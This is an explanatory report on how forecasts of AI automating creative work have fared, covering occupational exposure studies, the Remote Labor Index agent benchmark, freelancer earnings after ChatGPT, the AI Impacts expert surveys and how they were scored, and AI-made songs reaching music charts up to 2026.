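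"GPTs are GPTs" (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Some tasks were exposed directly, through an ordinary chat window, while others would need extra software built around the model, including image generators. The main measure gave the second kind half weight. If a job has ten equal tasks, of which six are directly exposed and two need extra software, its exposure is 60% on the narrowest measure, 70% on the main one and 80% if both kinds count fully.

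Human raters gave writers and authors 82.5% on the main measure, the second-highest figure of any occupation, and 100% on the broadest. Interpreters and translators got 82.4% on the main measure. Poets, lyricists and creative writers got 68.8% on the narrowest measure, which means the raters thought a chat window alone could halve the time needed for about two-thirds of their tasks. Jobs that need almost no preparation, such as dishwashing, averaged 6% on the main measure.

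Eloundou and colleagues found that, after controlling for several other measures of automation risk, occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated more likely to be automated tended to be slightly less exposed to language models. They attributed this to manual work, which a language model cannot do.

Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between speeding a worker up and replacing one, and they gave no dates, so their exposure figures are not forecasts of job losses. A copywriter who works twice as fast may earn more, or clients may want the same copy for half the money. The 82.5% exposure figure does not contradict Frey and Osborne's 3.8%, which is the probability that computers could do every task in the job. The two studies are comparable only in how they rank jobs. Eloundou's raters also knew language models better than they knew the jobs, since many had been hired to review OpenAI's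 models.

An experiment gives some idea of how generous the exposure estimates were. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to college-educated professionals. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports that those who used ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better. The time saving was large, but a little short of the 50% needed to count as exposed.

A second measure, in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), ranked telemarketers and university teachers of literature, languages and history among the occupations most exposed to language models. Frey and Osborne had also given telemarketers the highest probability of computerisation of the 702 occupations on their list. Their ranking did reasonably well on jobs that consist of speaking from a script or entering data, but badly on writing jobs, which it had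 placed among the least likely to be computerised.

### Agents on paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests capability more directly than task ratings, which are still opinions, by giving AI agents work that clients had paid freelancers to do. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes a written brief, the client's files and the finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

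An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must deliver the finished work without asking questions. Three people compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The mix of projects suits this question well, apart from a large gap in writing. Eight of the index's 23 categories come under Upwork's heading for design and creative work, including illustration, logos, graphic design, animation, game art and audio production. Music composition alone makes up about 6% of the projects. The index also covers architecture, interior design and game development. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing, business writing and copywriting because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little. They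 also left out photography, performing and any job that requires talking to the client.

In October 2025 the best agent, a Chinese-founded product named Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its few successes were on cheap jobs. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%. One agent sent an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, and some of the drawings looked like a child's. Most of the successes were on creative jobs, though. Agents matched the professionals at making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer from the backing track, and designing logos and a pair of Halloween advertisements.

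The scores then rose quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Some of this rise may be due to extra resources, because the Center, which had created the index with Scale AI, now gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise the work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

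The 41.3% covers every category, from ring design to spreadsheets, not just creative work. The Center noted that agents finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but that they still could not transcribe music in July. The time a freelancer had spent on a project did not predict whether an agent would complete it.

### The verdict on capability

The ranking was wrong about what machines can do. By 2026 a computer could write advertising copy, illustrate an article or produce a song that listeners would accept, but it could not clear a restaurant table and wash up. McKinsey conceded much of this in 2023, when its estimate of how much expert work technology could automate was 34 percentage points higher than in 2017.

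Frey and Osborne's probabilities have held up better than their ranking of occupations. They were estimating the chance that computers could do the whole of an occupation, and nobody has yet automated the whole of an author's or a designer's job. Even if an agent could do all of a designer's projects, the designer would still have to find clients and work out what they want, which the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure. Agents also struggle with ordinary office work. Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, so their 3.8% for writers may still prove far too low.

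"The Future of Employment" (2013) correctly identified robots' difficulty in handling irregular objects as a barrier to automation, and said it was unlikely to be fully solved in the next decade or two, but then underrated it. Washing dirty pans seems to require this skill, yet the paper gave dishwashers a 77% probability of automation. Its estimates used ratings from O*NET, a US database of occupations, which measure how demanding an ability is for people, and people find washing pans easy. The ratings of originality have the same flaw, because most people find it hard to write a competent slogan, but trained models turned out to find it easy.

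### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Losing work is different from being outmatched, and the effects of AI on work showed up first on freelance platforms, where clients can stop buying from one week to the next. Most studies of these effects use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in work that AI can do with the change over the same months in work that it can't. If posts for writing jobs fall from 100 a week to 75 while posts for manual jobs fall from 100 to 95, the method assumes that writing posts would have fallen to 95 without AI. The fall attributed to AI is therefore from 95 to 75, or about 21%.

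Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that job posts on one large platform for writing and coding work that AI could easily do fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

Hui and colleagues (2024) tracked freelancers' own histories on Upwork instead of job posts, and found smaller effects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports their finding that freelancers in writing-related services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release. Designers and image-makers had similar losses after the release of the image generators DALL·E 2 and Midjourney. The job-post study counted the work clients asked for, while this one counted the work freelancers got. A writer with fewer offers may also have taken other kinds of job or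 lowered their price.

A good reputation did not protect freelancers. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) summarises Hui and colleagues as finding that top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and perhaps worse, although the 2025 review notes that the losses among high-quality workers were not always statistically significant. This casts doubt on the common advice that AI will replace hack work but not talented workers.

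Translators, whom Frey and Osborne had placed in the middle risk group, did particularly badly. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared freelance translators with web developers and found that translators' work and earnings fell significantly after ChatGPT came out, while web developers' rose. It explains that a tool can bring in work by making a worker more productive or take work away by replacing the worker, and that which effect is larger differs between trades. The larger effect can also change as the tools improve. In some markets freelancers gained from the first ChatGPT and lost from GPT-4, so a gain in one year is weak evidence that a trade will be safe the next.

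Teutloff and colleagues (2025) also found falling demand for writing and translation, especially for short jobs, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Results for work that complements AI were mixed. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that demand dropped substantially in the parts of the market most exposed to ChatGPT. The direction of the effect on writing is well established by the standards of such research, but nearly all these measurements come from the first year or two after ChatGPT's release, when the models were far weaker than today's.

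Many freelancers now use the AI tools they are losing clients to. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, calls their position an "adoption bind". They work faster with AI, but so do their competitors, and clients can buy the same tools.

### Employees and the self-employed

Evidence from outside the platforms is more mixed. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. The evidence for translators is stronger, and some of it is Frey's own. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), he and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They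 estimated a shortfall of more than 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023, most of it before ChatGPT.

The strongest finding of no effect comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations, including journalists and marketing staff, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours did not change. The study ruled out an average effect of more than 1%. Danish employees have contracts and unions, which may delay effects that freelancers feel at once. The study's data also end in 2024.

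American payroll records suggest that employers are adjusting by hiring fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The clearest cases were software developers and customer service staff, so this is only indirect evidence about the arts.

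Frey and Osborne did not forecast employment. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and said they had left out wages, regulation and public resistance. The employment forecast came from people who took their list as career advice and told students that creative work would be safe. Within ten years, that advice was bad for people who sell words or pictures by the piece. It has not clearly failed for salaried writers and designers, though a beginner has more reason to doubt it than someone with a job. The jobs it warned students away from did not disappear in the expected time either. American employers had about 1.5 million heavy-lorry drivers on their payrolls in 2010, the year of the job figures behind the 47%, and about 2 million in 2023.

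## What machine-learning researchers predicted, 2016 to 2023

Frey and Osborne relied on the opinions of a small group. In May and June 2016, AI Impacts asked for dated predictions from a much larger group, researchers who had published papers at the two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. It repeated the questions about particular tasks, with the same wording, in 2022 and 2023. The answers are the best record of what people who build machine-learning systems expected them to do in the arts.

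### Four creative tasks

The 2016 survey listed 32 tasks, including folding laundry and winning at poker. Four involved creative work, if a school essay counts:

- a high-school history essay that earns a high mark and gets past software that checks for plagiarism
- a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", as a finished audio file
- a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift
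- a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list

Respondents estimated when a leading laboratory could do each task, whether or not any laboratory chose to. A researcher could therefore give an early date for the Top 40 song without expecting anyone to release one.

About half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The rest gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. These are the median answers:

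| Task | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| High-school essay | 2, 7, 15 | 25%, 50%, 90% |
| Top 40 song | 5, 10, 20 | 27.5%, 50%, 90% |
| Song in a given artist's style | 5, 10, 20 | 60%, 75%, 99% |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 10, 30, 50 | 1%, 25%, 62.5% |

By the middle column, the essay reached even odds in 2023, the two songs in 2026 and the bestseller in 2046.

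These figures come from small groups, because each researcher was asked about only four tasks, chosen at random. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers and counted 38 people for the Top 40 song and 27 for the bestseller, across both versions of the question. The number of years they gave for even odds varied widely, from 2 to 50 for the song and from 10 to 90 for the bestseller. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the introduction estimated that the whole survey would take 12 minutes and asked for "current best guesses".

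The respondents knew how quickly models were improving, but they probably knew less about what gets a song into the Top 40, where radio play and promotion matter as well as the tune.

### Two ways of asking one question

The framing effect appears in the answers about the Top 40 song. Researchers who gave years gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, but those who gave probabilities gave a median of only 27.5% within ten years. The gap was wider at 20 years, when the first group put the chance at 90% and the second at 50%.

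The ten-year figures, which people usually quote, are weak evidence on their own. Only 18 people gave probabilities for the song, and by Zhang and colleagues' count their ten-year answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 42%. A median of 27.5% could mean that only ten of the 18 answered below 50%. If half of all researchers would answer below 50%, a random 18 would include ten or more who did about four times in ten. The 20-year mismatch is harder to attribute to chance. About nine of the 18 should have said 90% or more, and at most five did, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

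The gap is even wider for the essay at 20 years. Researchers asked for a year gave a median of 15 years for a 90% chance, but those asked for a chance gave a median of 50% within 20 years. The Taylor Swift question went the other way. Researchers asked for a chance gave a median of 60% within ten years, while those asked for a year gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance. AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently" give later forecasts when asked for a chance instead of a year. Levermore disagreed after comparing the two versions for ten of the 32 tasks. Asking for a chance produced a later forecast for five tasks, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

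Larger samples later supported AI Impacts' finding that researchers generally predict earlier dates when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. In the 2023 survey, more than 800 people answered each version of a question about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those asked for years predicted a 50% chance within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities predicted a 50% chance within 34. Nobody has established why this happens, but being asked about 10, 20 and 50 years may make people think the event is a long way off.

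The effect makes it easy to summarise a survey misleadingly. AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* (2017) reported both sets of answers about songs and concluded that the two milestones were "likely to be reached in ten years". That fits the Taylor Swift answers, but the median chance of a Top 40 song within ten years was 27.5% on one version of the question and 50% on the other. The page's headline, that most researchers expected machines to make top-quality music by 2036, is closer to their answers.

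### How Levermore scored the forecasts

Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He used only the answers of researchers who gave their forecasts as years. Something counted as "feasible" if a laboratory could build the system within a year, so he checked what the researchers had expected to be feasible within the first five and a half years.

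Levermore then simplified each forecast to the probability for the latest forecast year that had already passed. The researchers had given the Top 40 song a 10% chance after five years and 50% after ten, so he used 10%. He also used 10% for the essay, though a straight line between the researchers' 10% at two years and 50% at seven would give nearly 40%. The year for which they had given the bestseller a 10% chance had not yet arrived, so he rounded its probability up to 10%. He acknowledged that this method made the experts look more conservative than they were and penalised them unfairly.

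Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had been achieved, but none of the four creative ones. The 10% forecast for each creative task therefore scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, close to a perfect 0. If he had judged one of them achieved, its forecast would have scored (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, raising the average over the 32 tasks by 0.8/32, or 0.025.

A recalculation from his published table gives the same overall Brier score that he reported, 0.21, and shows how much depends on a few verdicts:

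| Change to Levermore's verdicts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| School essay achieved | 0.24 |
| All four creative tasks achieved | 0.31 |

The last score is well above 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything. The researchers' good result therefore depends partly on the creative tasks still being out of reach in early 2023.

### Why the score is 0.19 in one version

The same arithmetic explains why two scores are in circulation. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, originally gave 0.19. According to a note in the version published by Rethink Priorities, the research group where he worked, he edited the post on 3 March after changing his mind about two tasks. These were beating the best players of the video game StarCraft and explaining a program's moves in a computer game, neither of which is a creative task.

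Both versions count ten tasks as achieved, so he must have removed StarCraft from the achieved list and added explaining moves. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task counts as achieved. The forecast for explaining moves was 10%, so counting that task as achieved raised its score from 0.01 to 0.81. That change accounts for the whole difference between 0.19 and 0.21.

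Other graders disagreed with Levermore about further tasks. Zhang and colleagues counted outperforming professional testers at Atari games as achieved in 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 program, but Levermore marked it as not achieved. Counting both Atari and the school essay as achieved would raise the score to 0.26.

### Were the researchers too fast or too slow?

Besides lengthening and shortening every predicted wait by a factor of 1.5, Levermore tried a factor of 1.2.

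| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| As given, but shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The shuffled result comes from a single random draw, but it suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks machines would manage first, as well as how fast the field would move. Levermore noticed, however, that progress had been faster than they expected in writing text and code, and slower in playing games and in robotics. This is the opposite of the usual assumption that machines would take over physical work before writing.

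### Counting only what laboratories had shown

Levermore explains his individual verdicts in an appendix, but most of his verdicts on creative tasks probably follow from one general rule, which was to count a task as achieved only if somebody had publicly shown a system doing it. By February 2023, no machine-written novel had appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list and no machine-made song had reached the Top 40.

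Levermore acknowledged that this rule probably undercounts, because the survey had asked about feasibility. He did not try to correct for this by guessing what laboratories could do in private.

A rule that counts only public results suits some tasks better than others. A laboratory that can beat professional poker players has good reason to arrange a match and publish the result, but little reason to write a novel, find a publisher and promote the book. The bestseller and the Top 40 song could therefore remain "not achieved" for years after they became feasible. This undercount also improves the forecasters' score, because Levermore had entered these tasks at 10%.

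Whether the essay milestone had been met is less clear. ChatGPT had been available for three months when Levermore wrote, and students were already using it for homework. Before ChatGPT, Zhang and colleagues had noted that language models might already be able to write the essay, but they knew of nobody who had tested them on it. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a second scoring of the same milestones, counts the essay as achieved in 2023, the year the researchers had given even odds. Like Levermore, it counts the two songs and the bestseller as not yet achieved.

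### A harder question in 2019

Between the AI Impacts surveys, Zhang and colleagues ran their own, mostly in September and October 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and used the forecasts of 296. To make the forecasts easier to score, they asked when each task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible.

The tasks changed too. The song now had to reach the Top 40, when before it only had to be good enough to do so. The bestseller had to be a novel that reached the list, so a short story no longer counted. The essay became a ten-page essay for a college class, and the Taylor Swift question was dropped.

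All these changes make the tasks harder or the dates later. If researchers gave an earlier date in 2019 than in 2016, their opinion must have changed, but a later date might be due entirely to the new wording.

The comparison also depends on how one combines the answers. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers. One method averages everybody's probabilities year by year. The other takes the median of each of the two numbers that define a curve and draws a single curve from them. Zhang and colleagues preferred the second because there is evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts and because extreme answers affect it less. These are the years with even odds:

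| Task | 2016, averaged | 2016, median curve | 2019, averaged | 2019, median curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2026 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Top 40 song | 2028 | 2039 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Bestseller | 2049 | 2059 | 2035 | 2034 |

The averaged forecasts for the song do not change between the surveys, while the median curves move nearly eight years earlier. The 2016 answers about the song give 2026, 2028 or 2039, depending on whether one uses the median year or one of these two methods. Any one of these dates by itself would make the experts seem much more settled than they were.

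The change in the bestseller forecast is more convincing, because both methods bring the date forward by at least 14 years even though the task had become harder. Zhang and colleagues suggested that recent advances in language models might be the reason. However, with 27 answers from 2016 and 35 from 2019, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in one of their tests. One 2019 respondent gave a 50% chance of a bestseller in 1,000 years.

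They also asked some of the 2016 respondents again, but very few people had answered any given question both times. Only one had answered the bestseller question twice, and that person's estimate of the time until the chance reached 50% had risen from 50 years to 70.

Another change makes the probabilities hard to compare. In 2019, the researchers who gave probabilities gave them for 1, 5 and 10 years ahead, instead of 10, 20 and 50. Their median probability of a Top 40 song within ten years was 60%, up from 27.5% in 2016. Some of that rise may reflect real optimism, but ten years may also have seemed longer because it was now the longest period on the list instead of the shortest.

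### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts reused the original wording in surveys of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both surveys. The 2023 survey covered authors from six conferences and journals instead of two and offered each participant $50. About 250 people answered for each task, so a few unusual answers affected the results much less than in the earlier surveys. However, the response rate was 15%, and heavily cited researchers were less likely to reply.

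ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues do not give medians for each task, but they do compare the two years' answers from researchers who gave years, leaving out the most extreme ones:

| Task | Fall in the average wait for even odds, 2022 to 2023 | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| High-school essay | 1.2 years | −0.2 to 2.7 |
| Top 40 song | 2.6 years | −1.2 to 6.5 |
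| Song in a given artist's style | 2.4 years | −0.5 to 5.2 |
| Bestseller | 6.1 years | 2.4 to 9.7 |

The expected waits for all four tasks became shorter, but only the bestseller's fell by more than chance could easily explain, and its fall was the largest of any of the 32 tasks. The wait for the essay shortened by about 1.2 years, roughly the 14 months that passed between the surveys. Its expected date therefore did not change, even though many students began handing in essays written by ChatGPT during that time.

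The survey's design helps to explain this. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the list, including those that machines had probably already done. Respondents could enter zero years for a task they thought machines could already do, but not a negative number, so the average stayed above zero if anyone still expected a wait. Zhang and colleagues had dropped poker in 2019 because a program had already beaten top professionals. It was back on the list in 2022 and 2023, and the combined forecast put it in the future. The forecast dates are therefore a poor guide to whether machines could already do a task.

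In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave machines at least even odds of being able to do 33 of 39 tasks within ten years. These 33 included all four creative tasks, so the forecast date for even odds of a machine writing a bestseller was 2033 or earlier, compared with 2049 when the same averaging method is applied to the 2016 answers. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gave at least even odds by 2028 for a song in a popular artist's style. That forecast had barely changed since 2016.

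Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, researchers in 2023 gave later dates for 15, despite seven years of rapid progress. The bestseller was an exception. A later date does not necessarily mean a longer wait, since the 2023 forecasts started seven years later. Levermore found that progress had been faster than expected in text and slower in games and robots, which may account for part of this pattern.

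The researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected machines to write a bestseller about 20 years before they could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help.

Grace and colleagues also asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over, and sorted the written answers into the US government's job categories. Computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field, came first with 91 answers, followed by science, health care and management. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth, with 39.

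AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In a 31 October 2025 FAQ on its blog, Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, said the results were "coming soon". The blog listed no newer post and no results from the 2024 survey.

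## Songs: forecasts against the music charts, 2023 to 2026

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed estimated what a laboratory could do, which outsiders cannot check. From 2023 on, most forecasts about songs concerned things that are easier to look up, such as whether an AI song would enter a certain chart or pass a certain number of streams by a certain date. Several of these forecasts are still hard to score, because it is often unclear how much of a song a machine made, and because in 2026 the organisations that compile the charts began deciding which AI songs to count.

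### A success by its authors' own grade

The investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital, publish the *State of AI Report*, a yearly review that makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades those from the previous year. In the October 2023 edition, he and his colleagues predicted that an AI-generated song would reach "the Billboard Hot 100 Top 10 or the Spotify Top Hits 2024", in the wording that TIME printed. They graded this a success in *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024), citing "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and another song that had reached No. 27 in Germany.

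Neither song supports the grade. "Heart on My Sleeve" came out in April 2023, six months before the prediction. It had 600,000 streams when Spotify removed it, according to the background notes to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million* (2023), and it never entered the Hot 100. The German song was on a chart that the prediction did not mention. Benaich and his colleagues named no song from Spotify's list. The first AI-generated song to enter the Hot 100 did so in the summer of 2026, and none had come near the top ten by early December. The prediction therefore failed. It allowed twelve months, and more than three times that has now passed.

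Learn Prompting's *Key Takeaways from State of AI Report 2024 and 2025 Predictions* also loosens the wording. It lists the prediction among those that "worked" but leaves out "Top 10", so any place on the Hot 100 would count. Burck shortened Simon's music prediction in much the same way in 1964. Even without "Top 10", the chart prediction was wrong in 2024.

Benaich would have been right if he had predicted only that an AI song would enter the top 50 of some national chart, because the German song did. If "AI-generated" had meant "made with any help from AI", he would have been right within weeks, because the Beatles' "Now and Then" reached No. 7 on the Hot 100 in November 2023. *Deep Learning Rocks*, a review of that year in AI music, describes how software separated John Lennon's voice from a crude old recording so that the surviving Beatles could play and sing along with it. Hardly anyone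 would call the result AI-generated, and Benaich did not claim that it fulfilled his prediction.

### How many listeners a chart place takes

The Hot 100 ranks songs each week by their combined American streams, radio play and sales, so it has no fixed entry threshold. A song usually needs several million streams, or the equivalent in sales and airplay, to get into the lower half, and far more to reach the top ten.

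Billboard, the trade magazine that compiles the Hot 100, also publishes many narrower charts. One of them, Country Digital Song Sales, counts only paid downloads of country songs, which few people still buy. About a thousand sales are enough to appear on it, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). At roughly a dollar each, those downloads would cost about $1,000. An AI song reported as "topping a Billboard chart" can therefore have an audience of a few thousand people, compared with millions for a song halfway down the Hot 100.

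### From a downloads chart to No. 58

The first AI acts to chart in America appeared on the narrower charts. Telisha Nikki Jones, a poet from Mississippi, used Suno to create the virtual singer Xania Monet, who in the autumn of 2025 became the first AI act to get enough radio play to enter a Billboard chart. In November, "Walk My Walk", by another virtual act called Breaking Rust, went to No. 1 on Country Digital Song Sales. Billboard told ABC News that month that at least six AI acts had charted in the previous few months.

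That same month a dance track called "I Run", by a virtual act named HAVEN, nearly became the first AI song on the Hot 100, Billboard's main chart. DJROBBLOG (2025), a blog that follows the charts, reported that a usually reliable data account had expected it to enter in the low 60s, but the song was missing when the chart came out. The blogger first guessed that Billboard wanted to keep the chart for human artists. Two days later Billboard said it had withheld the song because of a legal dispute, and that it reserved the right to do so with any song in an active copyright dispute that might lead streaming services to delete it. Spotify, Apple Music and others had already taken "I Run" down.

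Anyone who predicted an AI song on the Hot 100 in 2025 was therefore wrong, even though the public had apparently played and bought "I Run" enough for it to chart. Even if it had charted, people could have disputed whether it counted, because its producer, Harrison Walker, said the voice was his own, altered to sound like a woman's. If so, the song was AI-assisted rather than fully AI-generated.

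"Rubberz" reached the charts in the summer of 2026. Fenix Flexin and his producer, Purps On The Beat, insisted they had made it themselves, but evidence against them built up over several weeks. Medasin, another hip-hop producer, posted videos in which he easily reproduced the vocal style with the song generator Treblo and showed that the software repeatedly produced the same lyrical themes. He also pointed out that the filename of an early snippet contained "Sonauto", Treblo's former name. Fenix responded with a video of the song's stems, the separate recordings of voice and instruments that listeners don't normally have. Medasin then showed that ordinary software can split any finished song into stems, and Fenix eventually deleted his video.

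Treblo released a tool in August that checks whether a song came from its own model. When Stereogum tried it on "Rubberz", the result was "Very likely Treblo". Treblo says the tool's false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, but it measured this itself, and being credited with a hit song is good advertising for a song generator. Medasin's evidence is more persuasive because he had no such commercial interest and because the filename is hard to explain innocently. Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* reports that Fenix has since stopped pretending that people made the whole track. How much he and his producer contributed is still unclear.

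No AI-generated song is known to have charted higher on the Hot 100 than "Rubberz" by early December 2026. "Rubberz" peaked 18 places below the Top 40, the standard AI Impacts used in its 2016 survey.

### Higher places in Australia and South Korea

An AI-assisted version of "Like a Prayer" by the Australian producer Josh Fawaz reached No. 2 on the chart of Australian singles, which ranks only local acts, and spent 16 weeks in its top 20. Waworuntu (2026), in *AI Madonna rework was #1 on Australian radio charts*, reports that the song led the national airplay chart for four weeks and had more than 38 million Spotify streams by July. Fawaz changed the song's credits to list AI drums and vocals after journalists started asking about them. The big commercial networks kept playing it, and one increased its plays, according to The Music's *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music*. The song is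 good evidence that listeners and programmers will accept an AI voice, but it is weak evidence on whether a machine can write a hit, because Madonna and Patrick Leonard wrote "Like a Prayer".

The Korean No. 1 is a better test of composition. Its producers, Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk, had written for established Korean singers for a decade before they invented the act MEOMURU. Pyo (2026), in *AI music tops local chart*, reports that they used Suno for the melody and arrangement as well as the vocals, a larger role for the machine than some accounts describe. They then refined the melody and chords and corrected the AI singer's unnatural Korean pronunciation. The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026) calls the song the first to top Melon's chart with both composition and vocals made by AI.

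The song took nearly five months to reach the top after its release on 23 June. It spread as background music for short videos, with no fan club or television promotion behind it. By 14 October it was No. 3 on Melon, as The Straits Times' *AI-assisted song climbs South Korean charts* (2026) reported. An earlier AI-assisted song, "Forest of the Heart", had peaked at No. 89. Sudden jumps often come from organised fans or paid streams, so the slow climb suggests that the song rose because people liked it.

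On 29 November it also won *Inkigayo*, a weekly television programme that ranks new songs. *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate* (Pyo, 2026) describes this as the first win for an AI-made track on a Korean music show. According to *“Inkigayo” Responds To Controversy Over AI Project MEOMURU’s Win* (MLim, 2026), the song earned 4,883 of its 4,997 points for digital music, a category that makes up half of the possible total, and none for album sales, social media or live votes. Those last three categories reward devotion to a performer, and MEOMURU has no performer. Viewers complained, and the producers replied that they could not pick out particular songs to exclude.

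The critic Park Hee-a told The Korea Times that the song's success showed the public could no longer tell AI music from human music. A chart position can't show that, because it doesn't separate listeners who knew the vocals were AI and liked the song anyway from those who had no idea. Lee and Choi disclosed the AI vocals in the album description, but Melon puts no AI label on the track, and nobody has counted how many listeners knew.

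### What forecasters said beforehand

In June 2023, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER), which pools volunteers' forecasts, asked whether a new song with AI-generated vocals would pass 10 million Spotify streams by June 2024. A human voice put through an AI filter would count, but a song written by a chatbot and performed by people would not. The 117 forecasters' final estimate was a 71% chance, and the answer was yes.

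The winning song, "Welcome to My World" by the Korean group aespa, credits a virtual singer called Naevis, whom their record company describes as an AI artist with a newly created voice. The organisers spent some time investigating how the company had made the song before they accepted it. By September it had more than 26 million streams. But aespa had released it in May, a month before the question opened, so the forecasters were partly estimating whether the organisers would count a song that was already out. They did well to favour yes from the first day, but this is weak evidence that they could foresee new developments.

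The 2026 forecasts concerned the Hot 100. Improve the News Foundation's *Will an AI-Generated Song Chart on the Billboard Hot 100 Before 2027* collects about a dozen, from journalists and from prediction markets, where people bet real or play money on events. On Kalshi, a real-money market, the price on 14 May implied a 45.4% chance that an AI-generated song would appear on the Hot 100 during the year. Kristin Robinson, who covers music for Billboard, had predicted that one would. So had the critic Aisha Harris, who specified a fully AI-generated song "that we are aware of". They were right if "Rubberz" counts, though Harris's forecast may also depend on when people became aware that the song was AI-generated.

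Forecasts of a No. 1 varied much more. At the start of June, traders on Manifold, a play-money market, put the chance at 13%. The journalist Bryan Walsh gave a 60% chance that a wholly AI-generated song would top the Hot 100 by the end of 2026. That was higher than the chance Kalshi's traders gave of an AI song appearing anywhere on the chart, even though a song can't be No. 1 without being on it. In *No fully AI-generated song will reach #1 on the Billboard Hot 100*, EJ Fox gave a 75% chance that it would not happen. His forecast is safer than it looks, because the vocals, lyrics and music must all come from AI and someone credible must confirm it. A song like the Korean hit, with lyrics by two men, could top the American chart without proving him wrong.

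On Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20*, 911 forecasters gave a 26% chance in August that an AI-created song would enter the Hot 100's top 20 before 2027. Users' reasons for a higher figure included a report that half the songs on Spotify's viral chart for Sweden were AI-generated, and a mistaken claim that AI songs had reached the middle of the Hot 100 in 2025. None had, because Billboard excluded "I Run", and the same page lists that exclusion as a reason for a lower figure.

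| Forecast | Chance given | Result by early December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vocals pass 10 million Spotify streams by June 2024 (INFER, 2023) | 71% | Happened | 0.08 |
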